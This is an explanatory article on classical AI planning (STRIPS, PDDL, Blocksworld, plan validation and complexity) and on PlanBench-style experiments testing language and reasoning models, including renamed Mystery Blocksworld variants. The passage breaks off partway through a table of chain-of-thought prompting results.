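# Classical planning problems as tests of how reliably reasoning models plan

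## Planning problems, plans and plan checkers

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal. It began with robots such as Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that moved between rooms and pushed objects. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes the problem solver that planned Shakey's movements. Planning researchers have since created many artificial problems, such as stacking blocks, routing parcels or running a lift, along with programs that solve them and programs that check the solutions.

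Since 2022 researchers have also tested language models on these problems, which have exact rules, range from trivial to extremely hard, and have answers that a program can check. Early models did very badly. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, revised 2026), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found that GPT-3.5 solved none of their test problems, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 Google model, solved more of them than two winners of the 2023 International Planning Competition did. Researchers still disagree about what such a score shows about a model, and the disagreement depends on how a few terms are defined.

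### States, actions and goals

Classical planning, the simplest form of planning, assumes that the planner knows the starting situation completely, that every action has exactly one outcome, and that nothing changes unless an action changes it. It also assumes that actions happen one after another and have no duration (Aiello and Georgievski, *Introduction to AI Planning*, 2024). A real warehouse breaks most of these assumptions, but they ensure that every question about a plan has a definite answer.

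A *state* is the set of facts that hold at one moment. Any fact missing from the set counts as false. An *action* consists of three lists of facts: the *preconditions*, which must hold before anyone can carry the action out, the facts that the action makes true, and the facts that it makes false. The second and third lists together are its *effects*. If all the preconditions of an action *a* hold in a state *s*, the next state is

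*s′* = (*s* \ delete(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

Applying an action removes the facts it makes false, adds the facts it makes true, and leaves all other facts unchanged. A *goal* is also a set of facts, usually a small one, and a state meets the goal if it contains all of them, even if it also contains others. A *valid plan* is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when it is applied and the final state meets the goal.

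Planners read such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Drew McDermott and seven co-authors wrote the original definition for the first International Planning Competition in 1998, according to *PDDL papers*, a list of the language's versions from the planning conference ICAPS. A PDDL problem consists of two files. One describes the *domain*, the fixed rules of a family of problems, which specify the kinds of fact that can hold and the actions that exist. The other describes a single *instance*, with its objects, starting state and goal. The same domain file can be used with any number of instances. The basic part of the language, in which actions have only the lists described above, is still called STRIPS.

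### A problem with three blocks

The best-known domain is Blocksworld. A hand moves blocks about on a table, one at a time, and a block can carry at most one other block. Five kinds of fact describe any situation: one block is on another, a block is on the table, a block is clear (nothing lies on it and the hand is not holding it), the hand is holding a block, or the hand is empty. There are four actions, and `stack` looks like this in PDDL:

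```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?top ?base)
  :precondition (and (holding ?top) (clear ?base))
  :effect (and (on ?top ?base)
               (clear ?top)
               (hand-empty)
               (not (holding ?top))
               (not (clear ?base))))
```

The names with question marks are variables. Putting actual blocks in their place gives an action that the hand can carry out, such as `stack A B`, which sets A on top of B. Effects with a "not" in front are the facts that the action makes false. The other three actions have the same form:

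| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pick-up x` | clear x, on-table x, hand-empty | holding x | clear x, on-table x, hand-empty |
| `put-down x` | holding x | clear x, on-table x, hand-empty | holding x |
| `unstack x y` | on x y, clear x, hand-empty | holding x, clear y | on x y, clear x, hand-empty |
| `stack x y` | holding x, clear y | on x y, clear x, hand-empty | holding x, clear y |

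Now take three blocks. C lies on A, and A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. This little instance has a name, the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who wrote about it in the 1970s. It caused trouble for planners of the time that split a goal into parts and achieved one part after the other. A planner that begins with "A on B" moves C aside and puts A on B, and then has to take A off again to get B onto C. A planner that begins with "B on C" puts B on C straight away and buries A under two blocks. The way out is to start on the first part by freeing A, break off to put B on C, and only then return to A. Six actions do it:

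| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| start | | on C A, on-table A, on-table B, clear B, clear C, hand-empty |
| 1 | `unstack C A` | holding C, on-table A, on-table B, clear A, clear B |
| 2 | `put-down C` | on-table A, on-table B, on-table C, clear A, clear B, clear C, hand-empty |
| 3 | `pick-up B` | holding B, on-table A, on-table C, clear A, clear C |
| 4 | `stack B C` | on B C, on-table A, on-table C, clear A, clear B, hand-empty |
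| 5 | `pick-up A` | holding A, on B C, on-table C, clear B |
| 6 | `stack A B` | on A B, on B C, on-table C, clear A, hand-empty |

The last state contains both goal facts, so the plan is valid.

### Checking a plan

Suppose we change the second action to stack C on B instead of putting C on the table. The new action is legal, since the hand is holding C and B is clear. But the plan fails at step 3, which is unchanged, because `pick-up B` requires B to be clear and C is now on it. If we instead change only the last action, so that it puts A on the table rather than stacking it on B, all six actions are legal and the plan fails only because A is not on B in the final state.

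A plan checker catches both errors by simulating the plan. The usual checker is VAL, first built to check several thousand plans in the 2002 planning competition and described by Howey, Long and Fox (2004) in *VAL*. Starting from the initial state, it checks that the first action's preconditions hold, applies the action's effects, and does the same for each later action. It then compares the final state with the goal. For the six-action plan above, it checks fourteen preconditions and two goal facts.

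When a plan fails, the checker can report where. *SCOPE* (2026), a system that uses such reports to revise its plans, extracts the position of the failing action, the missing facts and the unmet goals. For the altered plan, the report would show that action 3 failed because the fact `clear B` was missing. VAL can also give advice on repairs, but it names only the facts that would have to change, not the actions that would change them. Howey and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, finding those actions means planning from scratch.

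VAL can itself be wrong. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that it accepted a flawed plan on some inputs and crashed on others where the domain, instance and plan were all correct. They wrote their own checker and proved it correct with Isabelle/HOL, a program for machine-checked proofs. Their formal definition of a valid plan takes 50 lines, compared with 224 for the matching code in VAL. A domain as simple as Blocksworld leaves little for a checker to get wrong, and a reader can repeat the check by hand.

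### Finding a plan

Finding a plan means choosing among many paths, whereas checking one means following a single path. At the start of the three-block problem, the hand can either unstack C or pick up B, and each action leads to further choices. There are 142 legal sequences of six actions from this state, and only one ends at the goal. Three blocks can be in 22 states, counting those in which the hand holds a block, and ten blocks can be in more than 100 million. Practical problems grow even faster. Aiello and Georgievski calculate that with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, there are 45 million ways to fill in the single action "load".

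A planner therefore has to search selectively. It typically works forward from the starting state and uses a heuristic, an estimate of how far a state is from the goal, to decide which branch to follow first. Modern planners derive the heuristic automatically from the PDDL description, so the same program can solve problems about blocks, parcels or lifts without advice specific to each. Examples include Fast Downward, which is widely used, and LAMA, which language models are often compared against.

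A planner is *sound* if every plan it returns is valid, and *complete* if it finds a plan whenever a valid one exists. Soundness alone is not enough, since a program that never returns a plan is sound. Forward search is both sound and complete if it goes back and tries the remaining choices whenever a branch fails. It applies only legal actions, and a classical problem has finitely many states, so the search must eventually find a plan or run out of states to explore. If it runs out, it has proved that no plan exists.

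In practice, a complete planner's guarantee holds only if it has enough time and memory. Corrêa and colleagues gave each of the three planners in their comparison 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per instance, and none solved every instance. If a planner reaches its time limit without finding a plan, a plan may still exist.

Language models come with neither guarantee. A model can write an illegal plan with no sign of an error, and it can miss a plan that exists. A checker lets anyone discard the plans that fail, as Corrêa and colleagues did, but it can't find the plans that the model missed.

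The task described so far is *satisficing planning*, in which any valid plan will do. *Optimal planning* requires a shortest plan, or one with the lowest total cost when actions have costs. The six-action plan is optimal because all three blocks have to move, and moving a block takes two actions, one to lift it and one to set it down. C must come off A, B must get onto C, and A must get onto B. A plan that began by picking up B and putting it down again would need eight actions, and VAL would still accept it.

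VAL can add up the cost of a plan, but finding out whether a lower-cost plan exists requires a search. *ProtoReasoning* (2025), a project that trains language models on planning problems, runs Fast Downward to find the lowest possible cost and marks a model's plan correct only if it is valid and has that cost. When speed matters more, researchers accept plans that may not be the best. *PDDLCoder* (2026), a system in which a language model writes the PDDL files, runs Fast Downward in a setting that returns the first plan it finds and stops it after a minute. Most tests of language models are satisficing tests, which accept any valid plan, so a high score is little evidence that the plans are low-cost.

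### Putting the problems to a language model

When a language model is tested, it takes the place of the planner, and the same checker is used. The model receives the rules of the domain and one instance as text. A script extracts the plan from the model's answer, and VAL simulates the plan. The usual score is *coverage*, the number of instances for which the model produced a valid plan.

The prompts differ between tests. In *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), the prompt gives the rules in English ("I can only pick up or unstack a block if my hand is empty"), one solved example and a new problem. The script turns each line of the reply back into a formal action, and if it cannot extract a plan, the reply counts as a failure. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a study of OpenAI's model o1, includes a prompt with almost the same English text but no solved example. Corrêa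 and colleagues supplied the PDDL files, solved examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. Each model had a single attempt and no access to tools, so it could not use a planner.

An example from Valmeekam and colleagues shows how such marking works. The red block was on the blue one, the yellow block was on the orange one, and the goal was to have orange on red. GPT-4 took yellow off orange, needlessly took red off blue, and then stacked orange on red. The plan used six actions when four would have been enough, but it counted as a success because every step was legal and orange ended up on red. In a separate test, GPT-4 was told that each action took one minute and was asked for the quickest plan. It gave the same six actions, which is a wrong answer in that test.

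GPT-4 was an ordinary language model that began its answer at once, so it wrote the first action of a plan before anything about the later ones. Developers train a *reasoning model*, such as o1 or DeepSeek-R1, to write a long intermediate text first, the *reasoning trace*. There it can track the state from step to step and drop a false start before it commits to an answer. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a user can also ask an ordinary model to write out its steps, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. In the earlier studies that Corrêa and colleagues review, this technique did not make models reliable planners. They think GPT-5's large gains over its predecessors probably come from its training on problems that require reasoning.

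A plan checker doesn't show how the model arrived at its plan. Some developers let researchers read the traces, which helps with that question. Blocksworld has been a stock example in artificial intelligence since the early 1970s, and a well-known recipe solves every instance by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up. The six-action plan above follows this recipe, which Corrêa and colleagues often found in the traces of Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model could write such a plan because it had worked out from the stated rules what each action permits, or because its training data contained many texts in which blocks are cleared and stacked in this order. Valmeekam and colleagues distinguish planning from "merely retrieving", but when a familiar problem is stated in familiar words, both can produce the same plan and get the same mark.

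Changing the words but not the rules should affect the two routes differently. Replacing every `stack` in the files with a random string of letters leaves the three-block problem exactly as hard for a planner, but should make it harder for a system that depends on having read about blocks.

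## What complexity theory says about these problems

How hard a planning problem is depends on its domain and on whether the plan has to be short. Complexity theory measures a domain's difficulty by how fast the time or memory a program needs for the worst instance of each size grows as instances get larger. It deals with yes-or-no questions, and *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks* (Helmert, 2006) examines two of them for each domain. *Plan existence* is whether an instance has any valid plan, which corresponds to satisficing planning. *Bounded plan existence* is whether an instance has a valid plan with at most a given number of actions, which corresponds to optimal planning.

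### P, NP and PSPACE

A question is in the class *P* if some program answers it for every instance in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the instance's size. If the time grows with the square of the size, an instance twice as large takes four times as long. Checking a given plan is in P because a program only has to go through the plan once.

*NP* contains the questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. One such question is whether a Blocksworld instance has a plan of at most *k* actions, since the plan is the proof. Finding the proof may take far longer than checking it. A question in NP is *NP-complete* if a program can translate every other question in NP into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time program for any NP-complete question would therefore give polynomial-time programs for all of NP,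 but nobody has found such a program. A question is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every question in NP.

*PSPACE* is the class of questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. The hardest of these are called *PSPACE-complete*. Everything in P is also in NP, and everything in NP is also in PSPACE. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) makes the usual assumption that PSPACE-complete questions are harder than NP-complete ones, and NP-complete ones harder than anything in P, but notes that nobody had proved even that P and PSPACE differ.

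Bylander's main result is that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. With *n* facts there are 2ⁿ possible states, and a shortest plan never visits a state twice, so it can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 actions. A program with limited memory can't store such a plan, but it can determine whether one exists. It checks whether a goal state can be reached from a starting state within *N* actions by trying every possible halfway state. For each one, it checks whether *N*/2 actions can lead from the start to the halfway state, and then whether *N*/2 actions can lead from there to the goal. It does both checks in the same way, reusing the memory from the first for the second. With 20 facts there are about a million states, but the halving goes only 20 levels deep, so the program stores only about 20 halfway states at a time. Trying every halfway state at each level makes the running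 time enormous.

Bylander shows that deciding whether a plan exists is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE by translating any computation that uses polynomial memory into a planning instance, with an action for each kind of step the computer can take. The problem stays PSPACE-complete even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. It can be solved in polynomial time if actions never make a fact false and preconditions only require facts to be true, because then no action can undo earlier progress.

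### Where the familiar domains fall

Bylander's result covers all STRIPS domains together, but a single domain can be much easier. *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning* (Hoffmann, Edelkamp and colleagues, 2006) charts the complexity results Helmert proved for about 30 domains, most of them from the first four International Planning Competitions. The table below gives a selection. The entry for Sokoban, a puzzle in which a warehouse keeper pushes boxes onto marked squares, comes from Bofill, Borralleras and colleagues (2023).

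| Domain | Task | Any plan | Plan within a length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | carry balls between rooms | P | P |
| PSR | restore power after a fault in the grid | P | P |
| Blocksworld | rearrange towers of blocks | P | NP-complete |
| Logistics | deliver parcels by truck and plane | P | NP-complete |
| Satellite, Rovers | collect images and data in space | P | NP-complete |
| Mystery | deliver parcels with limited fuel | NP-complete | NP-complete |
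| Freecell | the card game | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Airport | steer aircraft along taxiways | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Sokoban | push boxes onto marked squares | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

In many of these domains, it is easy to find a plan but hard to find a shortest one. Helmert (2001), in *On the Complexity of Planning in Transportation Domains*, explains why for Logistics. Without fuel limits, a planner only has to check that a vehicle can reach each parcel and take it to its destination, then deliver the parcels one at a time. A shortest plan has to combine trips. Suppose one truck has to bring something to every town and also carry parcels between towns. If a parcel goes from town A to town B, the truck should visit A first. If another parcel goes from B to A, the truck has to visit one of the two towns twice. With many parcels, such loops overlap, and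 choosing the fewest towns to visit twice is an NP-complete problem.

Fuel limits make it hard to find any plan at all. If each town has enough fuel for one departure and every town needs a parcel from the truck's starting point, the truck needs a route that visits every town exactly once. Deciding whether a road network has such a route is NP-complete. In Sokoban, the keeper can't pull a box back, so a wrong push can also put the goal permanently out of reach. Bofill and colleagues name these irreversible pushes as one source of the puzzle's difficulty.

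### The Blocksworld recipe and its cost

The recipe for Blocksworld is to unstack the blocks and then build the towers from the bottom up. If it leaves correctly placed blocks alone, its plans are at most twice as long as necessary. The argument follows Gupta and Nau's *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (1992), which measures plan length in moves. A move takes a block from one place to another, so it equals two of the actions in the Blocksworld table above.

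A block is misplaced if its position, or the position of any block beneath it, conflicts with the goal. Every misplaced block has to move at least once, if only to free a block beneath it, so a problem with *k* misplaced blocks needs at least *k* moves. One method puts the misplaced blocks on the table, which takes at most *k* moves, and then moves each to its final place, which takes at most *k* more. The resulting plan has at most 2*k* moves, so it is at most twice as long as the shortest plan.

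A three-block instance reaches this limit. Blocks B and C are on the table, A is on B, and the goal is to have A on C. The recipe takes two moves, first putting A on the table and then on C, while the shortest plan moves A directly onto C.

The guarantee fails if the recipe unstacks every block, including the correctly placed ones. *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning* (Fritzsche, Gestrin and Seipp, 2025) states the factor of two for this cruder version, but a correct tower of ten blocks that needs an eleventh on top is a counterexample. One move is enough, whereas the cruder version uses nine moves to unstack the tower and ten to build it again with the extra block, 19 in total. GPT-4's six-action plan in the earlier example wasted two actions in the same way.

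The recipe does better on average than in its worst case. Slaney and Thiébaux (1996) tested several methods of this kind in *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, using programs that handled ten thousand blocks in a second. They estimated that the plans are, on average, well below twice the optimal length. They also conjecture that the simplest method may be as good on average as an optimal one as the number of blocks grows.

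Gupta and Nau also identify why shortest plans are hard to find. Suppose A is on C and B is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and B on C. Each block sits on the other's destination, so one has to go to the table first, and moving the two blocks into place takes three moves. Gupta and Nau call this a deadlock. Moving one block aside can resolve several overlapping deadlocks, and choosing the fewest blocks to move aside is NP-hard. Picking the block that resolves the most deadlocks doesn't always give a shortest plan. In one of their examples, a single block resolves three deadlocks, but every plan that puts it on the table takes at least 16 moves, while another plan takes 15.

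The Sussman anomaly contains no deadlock. Gupta and Nau's simple procedure, which moves a block straight to its final place whenever it can, solves the anomaly in three moves that correspond to the six actions given earlier. The instance that defeated early planners is therefore easy to solve, even optimally.

### What a good score can mean

Helmert asked in 2001 whether planners that all do well in a domain do so because they are strong or because the task is simple. The same question applies to language models. A model that finds valid plans for large Blocksworld instances may be following a single recipe that never requires it to compare alternatives or backtrack. Keeping track of which blocks are clear and where each one lies, possibly over hundreds of actions, is still a real achievement, but it is different from search. The same problem arises in Logistics, where delivering parcels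 one at a time always works if a plan exists.

A tester who wants to measure search can ask for shortest plans on Blocksworld instances with several overlapping deadlocks, or use a domain such as Sokoban. No known algorithm solves every Sokoban instance quickly, and a wrong move can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Long plans alone are not enough, as the Tower of Hanoi illustrates. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of *N* disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, the other *N* − 1 disks have to be on the spare peg, and afterwards they have to move on top of it. If *T*(*N*) is the smallest number of moves, then

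*T*(*N*) = 2*T*(*N* − 1) + 1, with *T*(1) = 1,

which gives *T*(*N*) = 2ᴺ − 1. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take more than a million. Yet the player hardly has to think about any of them. Moving the smallest disk on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, leaves only one legal move in between. Writing out the whole plan takes exponential time simply because the plan is so long. A failure on a large instance can therefore come from a slip, or from running out of room to write, in a puzzle that requires no search.

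### Estimating the difficulty of one instance

A complexity class describes how difficulty grows over a whole domain, so it can't rank individual instances. A Sokoban level with one box next to its target takes a single push, while some Blocksworld instances are too hard for any known method to solve optimally. The class can also be a poor guide to how hard typical cases are in different domains. Airport is PSPACE-complete because aircraft can block one another so badly that the shortest plan has exponentially many actions. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a real airport has ample space for its few aircraft, and that PSR tends to be much harder for planners, although it is in P. *Blocks World Revisited* (Slaney and Thiébaux, 2001) studies how hard and easy Blocksworld instances are distributed and describes methods for generating random ones.

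Researchers who compare instances need a number for each one. One candidate is h_add, a heuristic based on the *delete relaxation*, a simplified version of the problem in which actions never make a fact false. Once a fact becomes true in the simplified problem, it stays true. As Bylander's result implies, finding some plan for this version is easy. For a state *s*, h_add gives each fact *p* a cost:

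- cost(*p*) = 0 if *p* already holds in *s*
- otherwise, cost(*p*) = the minimum, over all actions *a* that make *p* true, of 1 + the sum of the costs of *a*'s preconditions

The value h_add(*s*) is the sum of the costs of the goal facts. To compute these costs, a program starts with the facts that hold in *s* and lowers the costs of the others until none changes.

In the Sussman anomaly, C lies on A, B stands on the table, and the goal facts are `on A B` and `on B C`. The calculation needs five facts that don't hold at the start:

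| Fact | Cheapest action | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| `clear A` | `unstack C A` | 1 |
| `holding A` | `pick-up A` | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| `on A B` | `stack A B` | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| `holding B` | `pick-up B` | 1 |
| `on B C` | `stack B C` | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The sum for the two goal facts is 3 + 2 = 5, one less than the six actions of the shortest real plan. The sum misses `put-down C` because in the simplified problem the hand still counts as empty after lifting C, so it can pick up A at once. Hoffmann and Nebel (2001), in *The FF Planning System*, describe the same weakness in a planner that uses a related estimate. Its estimates in Blocksworld are "not so good" because the single arm seems able to hold many blocks at once.

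The value can also be too high, because h_add counts an action once for every goal that requires it. Taking ten parcels from X to Y by truck requires ten loads, one drive and ten unloads, or 21 actions. But h_add counts a load, a drive and an unload for each parcel, which comes to 30.

h_add is useful as a measure of difficulty because a program can compute it from the PDDL files without solving the instance, and renaming doesn't affect it. But it mostly reflects how long a plan is likely to be, so a Blocksworld instance with a hundred blocks gets a high value even though the recipe solves it without search. It can also miss dead ends. In Mystery, the simplified problem never uses up fuel, so h_add can give a modest value to a state from which no real plan exists. Hoffmann and colleagues list Mystery, Freecell and Airport among the domains where the delete relaxation can hide a dead end.

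### Whether transformers can learn to check long plans

Complexity classes apply to every possible program, but a language model is a particular kind: a neural network called a transformer, which learns from examples. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) ask whether a transformer trained to judge short plans in one domain can learn to judge much longer ones. The network reads the starting state, the plan and the goal, and must immediately classify the plan as valid or invalid.

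Their answer depends on whether counting is enough to check a plan. A transformer can combine information from all earlier positions in a text, which makes it good at counting how often something has occurred. Sarrof and colleagues build on C-RASP, a small formal language whose programs count earlier symbols and compare the counts. Previous research found that transformers that learn a task on short inputs usually succeed on longer ones if a C-RASP program can solve the task, and usually fail otherwise.

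Counting actions is enough to tell whether a fact holds if actions never make a fact false, because the fact then holds if it held at the start or if any earlier action made it true. Counting is also enough in domains that Sarrof and colleagues call *well-formed*, in which an action can make a fact true only if it was false, and false only if it was true. In these domains, the network can start with 1 if the fact held at the start and 0 otherwise, add the number of actions that made it true, and subtract the number that made it false.

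The Blocksworld rules given earlier are well-formed, so this works for the six-action plan. The count for `clear B` starts at 1, falls to 0 when the hand picks up B, returns to 1 when the hand stacks B on C, and falls to 0 again when it stacks A on B. In the faulty plan, the hand stacks C on B at step 2, so the count is already 0 at step 3, when it must be 1 for the hand to pick up B.

The method fails in a domain that allows redundant actions. Suppose adding a red ball to a bag that already contains one has no effect, and removing red balls leaves none in the bag. After "add, add, remove", the count is 2 − 1 = 1, but no red ball is left. The network would have to find the last action that affected the fact, and no C-RASP program can do this for plans of every length. Actions whose effects depend on the current state also cause problems. In the game Lights Out, pressing a light switches it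 and its neighbours on or off, so the result depends on whether the number of presses was odd or even. C-RASP can't express this either.

Sarrof and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, transformers can learn to judge arbitrarily long plans in all domains that are well-formed or have no negative effects. To cover longer plans that also involve new objects, they extend C-RASP with an operation that tests whether two object names match, without storing the names. For STRIPS in general, they prove only that some domains fall outside the guarantee. They note that 70% of the domains in the learning track of the 2023 planning competition come with generators that produce only well-formed instances, so the guarantee covers many standard tests.

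Experiments by Sarrof and colleagues agree with the theory. They trained small networks with GPT-2's architecture on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of 101 to 200. In Lights Out with state-dependent effects, the networks did no better than chance on the longer plans. The researchers then rewrote the same game with a separate action for each combination of lights, so that pressing a corner light became eight different actions. The networks judged the longer plans in this version perfectly, even though it had many more actions. In the domain with coloured balls in bags, accuracy stayed high for the well-formed version but fell with plan length when redundant actions were legal.

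The proofs make the strong assumption that training finds the simplest network that is right on every input up to a certain length, and they cover only some of the ways transformers represent word order. They also exclude chains of thought, so they set no limit on what a reasoning model can do when it writes down each state before moving on.

The theory covers checking plans, and Sarrof and colleagues warn that it does not easily extend to finding them. A domain can be well-formed and still very hard to plan in. In Sokoban, each push moves the keeper and a box from one square to the next, so a suitable PDDL description makes every effect a real change. Counting would then be enough to check a solution of any length, even though finding one remains PSPACE-complete.

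## The first renaming experiments, from GPT-3 to o1

According to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), Drew McDermott put renamed domains into the 1998 planning competition to check that the planners were general. A research group at Arizona State University later gave renamed problems to language models, from GPT-3 to o1-preview, the reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. Models from 2025 and 2026 have since beaten the scores the group recorded.

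### How PlanBench works

Valmeekam and colleagues assembled PlanBench largely from existing planning tools. Each domain needs a PDDL file that defines its rules, a generator that produces random instances, and templates for translating between PDDL and English. Fast Downward supplies reference plans. The benchmark initially covered Blocksworld and Logistics, with about 26,250 prompts.

Most of the published results come from 600 Blocksworld instances with three to five blocks, which need plans of 2 to 16 actions. These problems are small enough for a program to list every possible state. Five blocks have only 866, including those in which the hand holds a block. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave 50 people one instance each, 39 found a valid plan, and 35 of those found one that was as short as possible, although they weren't asked for the shortest plan.

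Finding a plan is one of eight tasks in PlanBench. GPT-4's scores from 2023 differ widely between them:

| Task | What the model has to do | Correct answers by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan generation | find any valid plan | 206 of 600 |
| Cost-optimal planning | find a cheapest plan | 198 of 600 |
| Plan verification | judge a plan and explain any error | 352 of 600 |
| Plan execution | give the state after a list of actions | 191 of 600 |
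| Replanning | find a new plan after an unexpected change | 289 of 600 |
| Plan generalisation | extend the pattern of an example plan | 141 of 500 |
| Plan reuse | use the first part of an example plan | 392 of 600 |
| Goal reformulation | recognise a goal in a different form | 348 to 522 of 600 |

The execution task requires no search, since the model only has to apply a given list of legal actions, in order, to a given state. GPT-4 got the final state right less than a third of the time, so many of its failed plans probably came from errors in tracking the blocks. In one version of the goal task, the new problem is identical to the solved example except for the order of its goal facts. Copying the example's plan would be correct, yet GPT-4 failed on 139 of the 600 instances.

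### The three-block problem under other names

PlanBench has two renamed versions of Blocksworld. Mystery Blocksworld uses real but misleading words: a clear block becomes "province", a block on the table becomes "planet", an empty hand becomes "harmony", holding a block becomes "pain", and one block being on another becomes "craves". The other version, Randomized Mystery Blocksworld, uses strings of random letters and digits. Here are the goal and the six-action plan of the three-block problem in each version, with the blocks still called A, B and C for easier comparison:

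| | Ordinary | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | `on A B`, `on B C` | `craves A B`, `craves B C` | `b6e9q4r60gagvdcn A B`, `b6e9q4r60gagvdcn B C` |
| 1 | `unstack C A` | `feast C A` | `wio5amhq7814n006 C A` |
| 2 | `put-down C` | `succumb C` | `kip9uw781pv62umn C` |
| 3 | `pick-up B` | `attack B` | `u64y1a9apusmslxb B` |
| 4 | `stack B C` | `overcome B C` | `j4gv801gnu2it0yj B C` |
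| 5 | `pick-up A` | `attack A` | `u64y1a9apusmslxb A` |
| 6 | `stack A B` | `overcome A B` | `j4gv801gnu2it0yj A B` |

The rules change in the same way. In Mystery Blocksworld, `overcome A B` requires `pain A` and `province B`. It makes `harmony`, `province A` and `craves A B` true, and `pain A` and `province B` false. These are the preconditions and effects of `stack A B` under other names. The initial state becomes `craves C A`, `planet A`, `planet B`, `province B`, `province C` and `harmony`.

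A planner uses a name only to tell whether two facts are the same. When it checks whether `overcome A B` is legal, it looks for `pain A` in the current state, just as it would look for `holding A` in the original problem. The renamed problem still has 22 states, the same actions lead from one to another, and h_add still gives the starting state a value of 5. In the group's tests, Fast Downward solved all 600 instances in all three versions and took the same average time on each version.

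### Scores before reasoning models

The earliest models solved few instances even with the ordinary names. In the first version of their study, from February 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues found that GPT-3 solved 6 of the 600 instances. InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, solved 41. Neither model solved any instance with five blocks. When the researchers replaced the solved example in the prompts that InstructGPT had answered correctly, its accuracy fell sharply. They inferred that the model was matching patterns in the example and had not formed an internal model of the rules. Later they trained GPT-3 on 1,000 other Blocksworld instances and their solutions, which raised its score to 122 of 600.

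GPT-4 did much better on ordinary Blocksworld, but renaming removed most of the gain. The scores below, out of 600, come from Valmeekam and colleagues. A dash means they reported no result.

| GPT-4's prompt | Ordinary | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, one solved example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| English, no example | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| English, example with each state written out | 214 | 54 | – |
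| PDDL, one solved example | 75 | 17 | – |
| PDDL, no example | 106 | 3 | – |

The ordinary and Mystery prompts in English differ in more than the names they use. The ordinary version explains the rules in everyday sentences, while the Mystery version lists which facts each action requires and changes. The Mystery prompt also describes stacking as "overcome object from another object", where "from" suggests the opposite movement. These differences could explain some of the drop in the English tests. But the PDDL files have the same form in both versions, and GPT-4's score on them without an example still fell from 106 to 3.

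Misleading words could also hurt performance by suggesting things unrelated to blocks. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro returned no answer to the Mystery prompts because its safety filter flagged them as possibly dangerous, presumably because of words like "attack" and "pain". GPT-4 did even worse with random strings, which have no such associations, so losing the familiar words seems to have hurt its performance more than the misleading words did.

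By the summer of 2024, the best score on ordinary Blocksworld had risen to 376 of 600 instances, or 62.6%. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported this score for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, which solved 5 of the same instances in Mystery Blocksworld. Claude 3 Opus solved 356 ordinary instances and none of the renamed ones. No ordinary language model in the comparison reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld, with or without a solved example, so two years of progress on ordinary Blocksworld had hardly carried over to the renamed version.

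The researchers also added a dictionary to GPT-4's Mystery prompt, translating every fact and action into ordinary terms. For example, it explained that "province object a" means that block A is clear and "harmony" means that the hand is empty. They suggested that GPT-4 work the problem out with blocks and translate the answer back. GPT-4 solved 10% of the problems this way, compared with about 35% when they were written in ordinary terms. Language models are good at translating, so a model that could combine the two skills should have come close to 35%.

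Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that any planning success these models had came from pattern matching, not reasoning, because reasoning should still work when the names change. Their data clearly support a narrower claim, that GPT-4 and its contemporaries depended heavily on the names. The scores alone don't show how the models used the familiar words, and later experiments have reopened that question. The 50 human participants saw only the ordinary version, so there is no human score on the renamed version for comparison.

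Valmeekam and colleagues marked GPT-4's ordinary plans again under more lenient rules, in which actions have no preconditions and never make a fact false. Under these rules, a plan passes if each goal fact either held at the start or is an effect of some action in the plan, regardless of order. About 39% of the plans still failed because they left out an action that the goal required, which is a worse error than putting the right actions in the wrong order.

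### Teaching a procedure in the prompt

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested whether the models only needed to be shown how to proceed. They used chain-of-thought prompts, whose examples spell out the reasoning behind each plan. They kept the ordinary names and tested GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Some prompts applied to any PDDL problem, others only to Blocksworld, and the narrowest only to Blocksworld problems in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower.

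Tower problems are about as easy as planning gets, since reading the goal from the bottom up gives the plan. The researchers generated 261 of them, with towers of 3 to 20 blocks, while the examples in the tower-building prompt showed towers of two or three. These are some of the results:

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| no example | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| examples with the state before and after each action | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
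| examples of the recipe for all Blocksworld problems | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
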